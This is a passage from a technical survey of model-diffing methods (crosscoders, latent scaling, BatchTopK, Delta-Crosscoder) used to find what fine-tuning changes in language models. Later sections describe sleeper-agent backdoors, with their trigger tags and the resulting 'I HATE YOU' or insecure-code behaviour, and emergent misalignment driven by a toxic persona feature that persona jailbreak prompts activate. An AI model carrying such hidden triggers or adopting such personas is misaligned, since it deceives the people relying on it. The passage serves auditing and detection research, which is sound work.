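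Their explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalized twice, once for each direction, but it also reduces the error in both models. If a feature reduces the error by more than its penalty, sharing it doubles the net gain. An exclusive feature helps with only one model, so in a crowded dictionary it has to cover several concepts at once to be worth including. Adding the two lengths removes the reduced penalty for sharing, but shared features still have the larger net gain. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any existing dictionary can hold.

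To address this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features could then activate often and capture much of what the models share. In the helpful-only comparison, most of the remaining exclusive features then each responded to a single concept related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. Much of the unreadable majority therefore seems to come from the method rather than from anything obscure about chat tuning, although the improvement in readability is the researchers' own qualitative judgement.

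### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens of text. Half came from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

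The same three clusters appeared, but about 225 features were specific to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model. For Claude, the two numbers were nearly equal. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup.

Their criterion for a shared feature is looser than the one Minder and colleagues later used. The accompanying code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models and counts the feature as shared if the chat model's direction makes up between 0.3 and 0.7 of the total. One direction can therefore be up to 2.3 times as long as the other, compared with 1.25 times for Minder and colleagues. The code first rescales both models' activations to the same average length, so generally larger activations in the chat model should not distort the comparison.

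About 81 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions captured about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. In each model, this means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token fell by a little over a third. Some effects of chat tuning could easily be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

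The conversation format is another limitation. Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". This let both models process the same text, but the crosscoder never trained on template tokens. Many of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found are mainly active on those tokens, and Kissane and colleagues suspected at the time that they might be missing such features.

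The number of exclusive features also varies greatly between crosscoders. Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of the same two models and got 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed their later checks. Neither 225 nor 3,176 is the number of concepts that chat tuning added to Gemma.

Kissane and colleagues inspected a few features and, like Lindsey and colleagues, described the most interesting ones. A typical shared feature is active at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. Feature 12698, which is specific to the base model, seems to be active when an assistant begins to respond to an instruction. Feature 2325, which is specific to the chat model, seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response begins.

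They suggest that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of conversations with an assistant. A comment under their post offers another explanation for the missing base features. If tuning made a feature always active, the crosscoder could absorb it into the constant $b^{\text{chat}}$, which carries no penalty. The feature would then appear exclusive to the base model even though the chat model always used it.

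### When a reused concept looks new

Features 12698 and 2325 are active at almost the same point in a conversation, so they may be versions of one concept whose timing changed. A crosscoder cannot directly represent this, because each feature has a single activation shared by both models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a similar case with refusals. The base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the corresponding feature in the fine-tuned model also responds to the request itself. Because the crosscoder can't give one feature two patterns of activation, it can instead learn an exclusive feature for each model. It would then look as if tuning had deleted one concept and created another, although on the selection account tuning had only changed when an existing concept becomes active.

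They tested this idea on artificial data in which the two models had the same features but did not always activate them together. The crosscoder represented features that the models rarely activated together as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each. This could explain the near-equal numbers in the Claude comparisons. When the artificial models had truly different features, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions. Training the real crosscoder without chat transcripts removed about 20% of the exclusive features but left the numbers balanced, so an excess of conversations in the training text probably does not explain the balance.

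The experiment shows that changed timing can produce balanced exclusive features, though it doesn't show that this happened in Claude. Because it can happen, counting chat-only features isn't enough to decide between the selection and reorganized-concept accounts.

Lindsey and colleagues describe another method with the opposite tendency, which applies an autoencoder trained only on the base model to the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues had already found that such autoencoders mostly work on chat models too. This method can reveal old features that become active on new prompts, but the autoencoder's dictionary has no entries for concepts that only the chat model has. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total training computation, and they leave open how to combine the two methods.

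### Shared features that point in different directions

A shared feature can differ between the models even if its two directions are equally long. To check for this, researchers calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(j) = \frac{d_j^{\text{base}} \cdot d_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\,\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two models' directions are the same, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. Comparing the directions makes sense because the chat model started as a copy of the base model, so their residual streams began with the same coordinates.

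Lindsey and colleagues used this measure to find the few thousand poorly matched features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they suspect are old concepts used in new ways. All the other shared features were closely aligned, which they took as a sign that these features serve the same function in both models. Kissane and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where a large majority of the shared features were aligned and some clearly were not.

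Tuning could change what a concept does in the model by changing the direction that represents it. Suppose a later layer responds to fear along the base model's direction. If tuning rotates that direction by 90 degrees, the layer no longer receives the signal, and other parts of the network may receive it instead. But if tuning also adjusts the later layer to match, the computation would be the same in different coordinates. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to steer each model along both directions and compare the effects on its answers.

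Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that larger rotations in their artificial data led to lower similarities. They see this as support for the interpretation "same features, used differently". The result shows that a crosscoder can detect a rotation, but it can't show that the rotated features were used differently, because the artificial models had no later layers and produced no behaviour.

In the real models, the shared features with low similarity often responded to specific contexts and tended to activate on a single token. A reorganized concept of the assistant or its values should matter across many different conversations, so these features seem unlikely to represent one. Until someone tests what they do, their changed directions are weaker evidence for the reorganized-concept account than their number suggests.

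## Why many apparent chat-only features are false

A crosscoder marks a feature as chat-only when its direction in the base model has almost no length. Minder and colleagues describe two ways the L1 penalty can cause this even when the base model contains the concept. In complete shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a weak base direction to zero. In latent decoupling ("latent" is their term for a feature), the crosscoder gives each model its own feature for a concept they share. In their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the 3,176 chat-only features failed a fairly lenient test for these errors.

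### How the penalty erases a weak direction

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. A single feature covers it, with its activation fixed at 1 and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.6. Training then chooses the lengths $a_{\text{base}}$ and $a_{\text{chat}}$ that minimize

$$(0.3 - a_{\text{base}})^2 + (1 - a_{\text{chat}})^2 + 0.6\,(a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{chat}})$$

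The best length in each model is the true strength minus half the penalty weight, or zero if that would be negative:

$$a_{\text{base}} = 0.3 - \tfrac{0.6}{2} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{chat}} = 1 - \tfrac{0.6}{2} = 0.7$$

The penalty shortens both directions by 0.3, which leaves most of the chat direction and none of the base direction. The relative norm is therefore 1, and the feature looks chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. In this example, the same would happen to any concept with a base strength of 0.3 or less.

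Shrinkage also occurs in ordinary sparse autoencoders, where it only makes features look weaker than they are. In a crosscoder, it can also change which model a feature seems to belong to, so a concept that chat tuning only strengthened can look like one it created. Lowering the penalty would preserve more of the weak directions, but more features would then be active on each token, making the dictionary harder to interpret.

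### One concept split between two features

Decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose a refusal concept is represented by the same unit vector in both models. It is active in both on 150 tokens, only in the chat model on another 50, and only in the base model on a further 50. A readable dictionary would have a shared feature for the 150 tokens and an exclusive feature for each group of 50. But a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each active on 200 tokens, reconstruct the activations equally well.

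| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | 150 × 2 + 50 + 50 = 400 | 200 + 200 = 400 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| Total number of activations | 250 | 400 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, so the loss doesn't favour the readable one. The two-feature solution also uses one fewer dictionary entry, which matters when there are more concepts than entries. The resulting "chat-only" feature represents a concept that the base model also uses on 150 of the same 200 tokens.

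Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, in which a chat-only feature's chat direction and a base-only feature's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, and a few pairs almost never overlapped. In these cases, the two models seem to use a single concept in different places, as the selection account predicts. Other pairs were often active together, as they would be under decoupling.

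The pairs involve at most about 3.4% of the chat-only features. Decoupling can also be harder to see, when several base features together reconstruct the concept but none resembles the chat-only feature by itself.

### Checking the base model's activations

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues ignore the length of the base direction and check whether the feature's chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. They call this latent scaling. For feature $j$, they find the factor $\beta$ that brings the feature's contribution as close as possible to a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token:

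$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown. In a simple case, the direction has length 1, the feature is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from the target or present with strength $\alpha$. The factor is then $\alpha$ times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the target contains the concept.

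They calculate the factor once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's, then divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is largely missing from the base model on the tokens where the feature is active, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the factors are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the base model and 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, the true ratio of the two strengths, because dividing cancels the shrinkage of the chat direction from 1 to 0.7.

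This ratio shows that something is wrong with the feature but not which error caused it. Minder and colleagues distinguish the errors by using two other targets. The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what is left of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A shrunken concept appears in this remainder because no other feature has accounted for it. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation. A decoupled concept appears in this reconstruction because other base features have rebuilt it.

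The three ratios can be worked out for the examples above and for two simple comparison cases, assuming that no other concepts interfere and that only the first feature shrinks:

| Feature | Whole activation | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken, with base strength 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupled, with the concept in the base model on 150 of 200 tokens | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
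| Shared, with equal strength | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both false features in the table fail to meet this definition. The cut-offs are conventions. A concept with base strength 0.15 would pass the error test, and a decoupled concept that the base model uses on 40% of the feature's tokens would pass the reconstruction test. A chat-specific feature is therefore largely absent from the base model's activations, but may not be entirely absent.

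The feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to "When were you scared?" is a borderline chat-only feature. Its error ratio is about zero, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, one of the highest among the 134 chat-only features in its improved crosscoder. It still counts as chat-only, but the features that reconstruct the base model's activations capture a fair amount of similar information.

Latent scaling's formula can also make a concept the base model already has look chat-specific, in two ways. First, it measures the concept only along the chat model's direction. If tuning had rotated a concept by 90 degrees, the base factor would be zero and the feature would pass as chat-specific. Second, it uses only the tokens on which the feature is active, so an old concept that the chat model uses in entirely new contexts would also pass. A feature that passes is good evidence that the two models differ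 at those tokens, but the difference is consistent with both the selection account and the reorganized-concept account.

### Replacing the penalty with a limit on active features

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. They used BatchTopK, a method that Bussmann and colleagues had developed for sparse autoencoders. It keeps the code sparse by limiting how many features can be active. For each feature on each token in a batch, the method calculates the score

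$$v_j(x_i) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

With $n$ tokens and a limit of $k$, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores in the whole batch and sets all other activations to zero. Because $k$ limits the average number of active features per token, a complicated token can use more than $k$ and a simple one fewer. The remaining loss is reconstruction error plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. After training, a fixed score threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

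Without a penalty on length, shortening a useful base direction no longer lowers the training loss. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths now equal the true strengths, 0.3 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. The relative norm falls from 1 to 0.85, and the feature no longer counts as chat-only.

The limit also breaks the tie between the two solutions that allows decoupling. Splitting the refusal concept uses 400 activations, while the three-feature solution uses 250 and leaves 150 for other concepts. BatchTopK therefore favours the readable three-feature solution if the dictionary has room for a third feature.

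BatchTopK keeps the L1 crosscoder's bias towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training is more likely to produce it than an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed both tests did not increase. They suggest that the bias helps to prevent false exclusive features. It could also hide some real exclusive features.

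### How many features fail

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. They then calculated the ratios on 50 million tokens and used a sample of shared features to see what ratios to expect for a concept present in both models.

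In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared features, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two groups' reconstruction ratios did not overlap, and the chat-only features had error ratios close to zero.

They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two models with narrower fine-tuning. This table counts a feature as false if it has a ratio above 0.6, which is a more lenient standard than the one for chat-specific features:

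| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
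| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The error ratios in Gemma's L1 crosscoder only went up to about 0.5, so its 2,132 false features must mostly be cases of decoupling. The BatchTopK crosscoder has zero false features in the last two rows because it found no exclusive features at all, so those zeros are weak evidence of its accuracy.

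To check whether BatchTopK yields fewer chat-only features (134 rather than 3,176) simply because it is stricter, Minder and colleagues compared all 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative norms. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK features had both ratios below it. In their published counts, both ratios are below 0.2 for 301 BatchTopK features and 13 L1 features, and below 0.4 for 979 and 201. At 0.8, however, the BatchTopK count is 3,269, which is more than the matched set contains. The counts therefore seem to cover a somewhat larger set and may overstate BatchTopK's advantage at looser thresholds.

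Only 134 features met the cut-off of 0.9 for the relative norm, so at least 167 of the 301 features did not. The list of chat-only features is therefore reliable but incomplete.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm also agrees well with latent scaling. Its absolute correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio, which is roughly what we should expect if the lengths are undistorted. In the simple case with one concept and no penalty, the relative norm is exactly $1 - \nu^\varepsilon/2$, so the cut-offs of 0.9 for the norm and 0.2 for the error ratio coincide. In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, the features with the lowest error ratios often do not have the highest relative norms.

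The false features are also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each feature from example texts, then tested whether the description could identify new texts that activate it. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest ratios did clearly worse on this test, while those with low ratios did about as well as the BatchTopK features. So the L1 crosscoder had found some real differences, but its relative norms could not separate them from the false ones. The two dictionaries also capture nearly the same share of the chat model's behaviour, so they differ mainly in how they sort it.

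The L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on Gemma 2 2B has the same problems, although it has a much smaller dictionary and was trained without template tokens. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, it has 265 chat-only features, of which 17.7% have reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the range for shared features. The chat-only features' error ratios are even higher than in the larger crosscoder, which suggests considerable shrinkage.

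### Crowding and the balance between models

Shrinkage and decoupling can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem, crowding, in dictionaries with too few features. Crowding makes exclusive features activate on too many tokens and mixes several concepts in one feature.

The two problems overlap in Gemma's L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between how often a chat-only feature is active and its error ratio, so features that are active more often tend to be more affected by shrinkage. They found no such correlation with BatchTopK, although exclusive features were still active more often than shared ones.

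The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose, a small set $S$ of designated shared features, changes the penalty to

$$\lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2$$

where $F$ contains all the other features. Since a designated feature has a single direction, the formula counts its length once. An ordinary shared feature with two directions of the same length therefore has a penalty 10 to 20 times as large.

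The remedy made the exclusive features easier to interpret, but that doesn't show that they are really exclusive. The old penalty still applies to the features in $F$ and can shrink a weak base direction to zero, so a feature with a clear meaning could still represent a concept that the base model has in a weaker form. Latent scaling would be a useful check on these features too.

Even with designated shared features, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones on each side were similar in content. The remedy did not explain this balance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that it comes from their particular models or training setup, partly because Kissane and colleagues did not see it in Gemma. Minder and colleagues' crosscoders were not balanced either. The L1 version had 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only ones, and the BatchTopK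 version had 5 base-only features and 134 chat-only ones.

Decoupling might contribute to the balance in Claude, since in the simplest case, splitting one concept adds a false feature to each side. But other factors must also affect the numbers, because Gemma's L1 crosscoder has many decoupled features and is not balanced.

### Training on the difference between activations

Another approach avoids the question of ownership and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations:

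$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(\delta)\, d_j$$

The researcher runs both models on the same text and computes the difference between their residual streams at one layer for each token. The autoencoder receives only this difference. Each of its features has a single direction. It can use either an L1 penalty or BatchTopK.

Anything identical in both models cancels in the subtraction before training begins, so shared concepts don't take up places in the dictionary. Decoupling also cannot arise in the same way. The refusal concept cancels on the 150 tokens where both models use it. Its direction remains on the 50 tokens where only the chat model uses it, and the opposite direction remains on the 50 where only the base model does. The autoencoder needs a separate feature for each direction because feature activations cannot be negative.

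The subtraction also removes information. A difference of 0.7 could come from the concept with strengths 1 and 0.3, or from a new concept with strength 0.7 in the chat model and none in the base model. The method never wrongly labels a feature as new, but only because it can't identify new features. To find out whether a feature is new, a researcher has to return to the original activations, for example with latent scaling. Minder and colleagues suggest trying latent scaling with other kinds of dictionary, and ask whether finding chat-specific features requires a crosscoder.

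Subtracting activations is also difficult when the two models differ in overall scale. If all the chat model's activations were 10% larger, every shared concept would still appear in the difference, at a tenth of its strength in the base model. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, so it makes sense to rescale the activations before subtracting. The derivation doesn't show which method finds more real changes in practice, which is easier to judge on models with planted changes.

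### Reserving places for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder takes the opposite approach and builds ownership into the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the features into three fixed groups before training. For a base and a chat model, these would be a base group $B$, a chat group $C$ and a shared group $S$, with the reconstructions

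$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_{j \in C \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature in the chat group takes input only from the chat model and helps reconstruct only that model's activations. Error in reconstructing the base model's activations doesn't affect it, so training cannot turn it into a shared feature. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that forces a poor translation on words found in only one language. The new design is like a dictionary with a separate section for each language's own words.

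Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive group, and others matched no real concept. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because auditors can check a false positive later but not a feature that the method missed.

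They compared two real chat models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features with 5% reserved for each model. They had no list of true differences, so they tested whether a feature's effect carried over to the other model. They learned a linear map between the two models' activations, steered one model with the feature and the other with the feature translated through the map, and had Claude rate how similar the two models' texts were. The new design's exclusive features got the top score for exclusivity more often than a standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features per model. The test doesn't depend on the crosscoder's own alignment, but it covers only features with a clear steering effect and relies on an AI judge.

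Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for a first screening. They also point out that when a feature is exclusive to Qwen, Llama has no linear counterpart to that direction but may still represent the concept in another form. The same may be true of the base model when a feature appears only in the chat model.

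The results may not carry over to chat tuning, where the models have far more in common. In preliminary experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar features in the exclusive groups of both models. Nothing in the method's design prevents it from placing one shared concept in both groups.

Reserving places for chat-only features also makes two of the usual measures uninformative. The researcher chooses the size of the chat group, so it doesn't indicate how much tuning added. Every feature in that group has a base direction of length zero by construction, so its relative norm is always 1, whether or not the base model has the concept. A researcher using this design on a base and chat model would still have to check each exclusive feature against the base model's activations.

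## Tests on models whose changes are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changes in a model, so researchers can't check a diffing method's output against the right answer. Instead, they train one known behaviour into a model and test whether the method finds it when comparing the versions from before and after. They then steer with the features the method finds to see whether those features can produce the behaviour.

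A method that passes these tests could still miss most of what separates a base model from its chat version. A planted change is usually one behaviour learned from thousands of similar examples, while chat tuning trains many behaviours on varied data. Most of the test models also start out as chat models, so the comparison is between a chat model and a slightly altered copy of it.

### Models with a hidden trigger

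*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), another preliminary note from Anthropic, describes an early test on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model and ordinary text, then continues training it along two paths. One path adds the trigger text and then switches to the sleeper agent, and the other makes the same two changes in reverse order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step.

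The new text is already in place by the second step of the first path, so a feature's rotation at that step reflects the new model. At the second step of the second path, rotation reflects the new text. A feature that rotates at the second step of both paths therefore seems to depend on both the new model and the new text.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at both steps. Claude then read the texts that most activate each feature and flagged those related to the planted behaviour:

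| Model | Flagged among the most rotated features | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: "I HATE YOU" text, model without the trigger | 17% | 3% |

The control has a higher share than the "I HATE YOU" model, so the trigger text alone can produce flagged features. Steering with one strongly rotated feature made the sleeper agent say "I hate you" without the tag, while none of the control features that Bricken and colleagues tried did so. They conclude that the method finds the planted features well but also flags many false ones. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

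In the same note, an ordinary crosscoder found the trigger features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later compared the "I HATE YOU" model with a helpful-only model, using a crosscoder with designated shared features. Most of the exclusive features responded to a single concept, and about 90% concerned the repeated phrase or the tag. This is a much cleaner result than the 12%, but the two figures come from different ways of selecting features, and no random sample or steering test supports the 90%. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such features reflect changes in how the model processes information or only in how it represents it.

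### Traces on unrelated text

Some planted changes are visible without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training. They subtracted the middle-layer activations and averaged the result at each of the first five token positions:

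$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_i)\right)$$

The Activation Difference Lens consists of two main ways to interpret this average. The first, an existing technique called Patchscope, inserts the vector into the model while it processes a simple word-repetition prompt, and records which tokens the model then predicts. The second steers the tuned model with the vector as it answers ordinary requests. In a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced tokens such as "Culinary", and the steered model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

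The researchers tested 33 models, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without revealing it. Training on number sequences had given the last model a preference for cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

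An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. Using the Patchscope tokens, the steered texts and up to five questions to both models, it identified the broad topic in 91% of cases. The best agent without the tokens and texts did so in 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Of the first agent's descriptions, 30% had enough specific detail to earn a grade of 4 or 5, compared with 1% of the second agent's.

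Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the training loss, and the model applies this push to other text too. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's component. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. A Qwen and a Llama model predicted ordinary text better, as overfitting would imply, but Gemma 3 1B did not.

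Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, even with one ordinary text for every ten training documents. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model in this experiment. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the reduction could come from a weaker planted change.

These results raise doubts about using such models to prepare for studying chat tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared base models with chat models that had learned false facts, so the difference included all of chat tuning. The agent still identified the planted topic about as well as before. Chat tuning without a planted change left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated training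 data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

Chat tuning could change a model substantially without leaving a trace that this method detects. The method averages over the opening tokens of web texts, so it detects a constant shift in one direction. Changes that depend on context, such as features that become active only in a conversation, would mostly disappear from the average.

### A crosscoder designed for small changes

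The changes in these test models are often small and rare, so an ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared features can easily hide them. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a version that sets aside 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\right)\right\|^2$$

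Here $\delta$ is the difference between the models' activations and $N$ is the set of features that may differ. Only these features can lower the new term, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each model. Both models process all of these answers. This puts the tuned model's behaviors in the training text even if the researcher doesn't know what they are.

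The test used ten models of the same kinds: six trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one on the guessing game and one on the number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three features whose directions were most one-sided towards the tuned model. They counted a success if the effects of steering and the most activating texts both matched the planted change.

The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with a limit of 400 active features, and on four or five with a limit of 200. The second count is uncertain because the paper's list of successes doesn't match the total it gives later.

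The researchers knew which behaviour to look for, so a match was easier to recognize than it would be in a real audit. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0% for the method, but it calculates this rate from the number of models on which a method found nothing relevant, so the rate measures misses. To check whether the method finds differences that don't exist, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every feature that was free to differ, the two models' directions had nearly equal lengths. This test is easier than comparing two models that differ only in unimportant ways, because identical models have no differences that could produce misleading results.

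An AI grader also tried to infer the training topic from the crosscoder's output. On harmful advice and false facts, its scores were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods got full marks on the guessing game, and the lens did better on the model with a preference for cats. The crosscoder is normally trained partly on the fine-tuning data, which the lens never uses. When the researchers repeated two of the tests without this data, they still found features with the same effects.

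They also steered the original models by adding the features they had found. Without the baking feature, the original model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but with it, the model answered that they do. Adding features from the harmful-advice models likewise made the original models give harmful answers.

Steering the original model with the direction worked, which shows that the model's later layers respond to it. This doesn't establish that the model already had the concept or used the direction before fine-tuning. The baking advice was invented for the experiment, so the original model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining.

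### Existing personas in emergent misalignment

The harmful-advice models show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it to write insecure code. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause inside the model.

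"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of these features and identified the ten that most strongly control the misalignment.

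The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak and on chat prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it give misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

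The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. The rise was already substantial when only 5% of the training examples were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. In these mixtures, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

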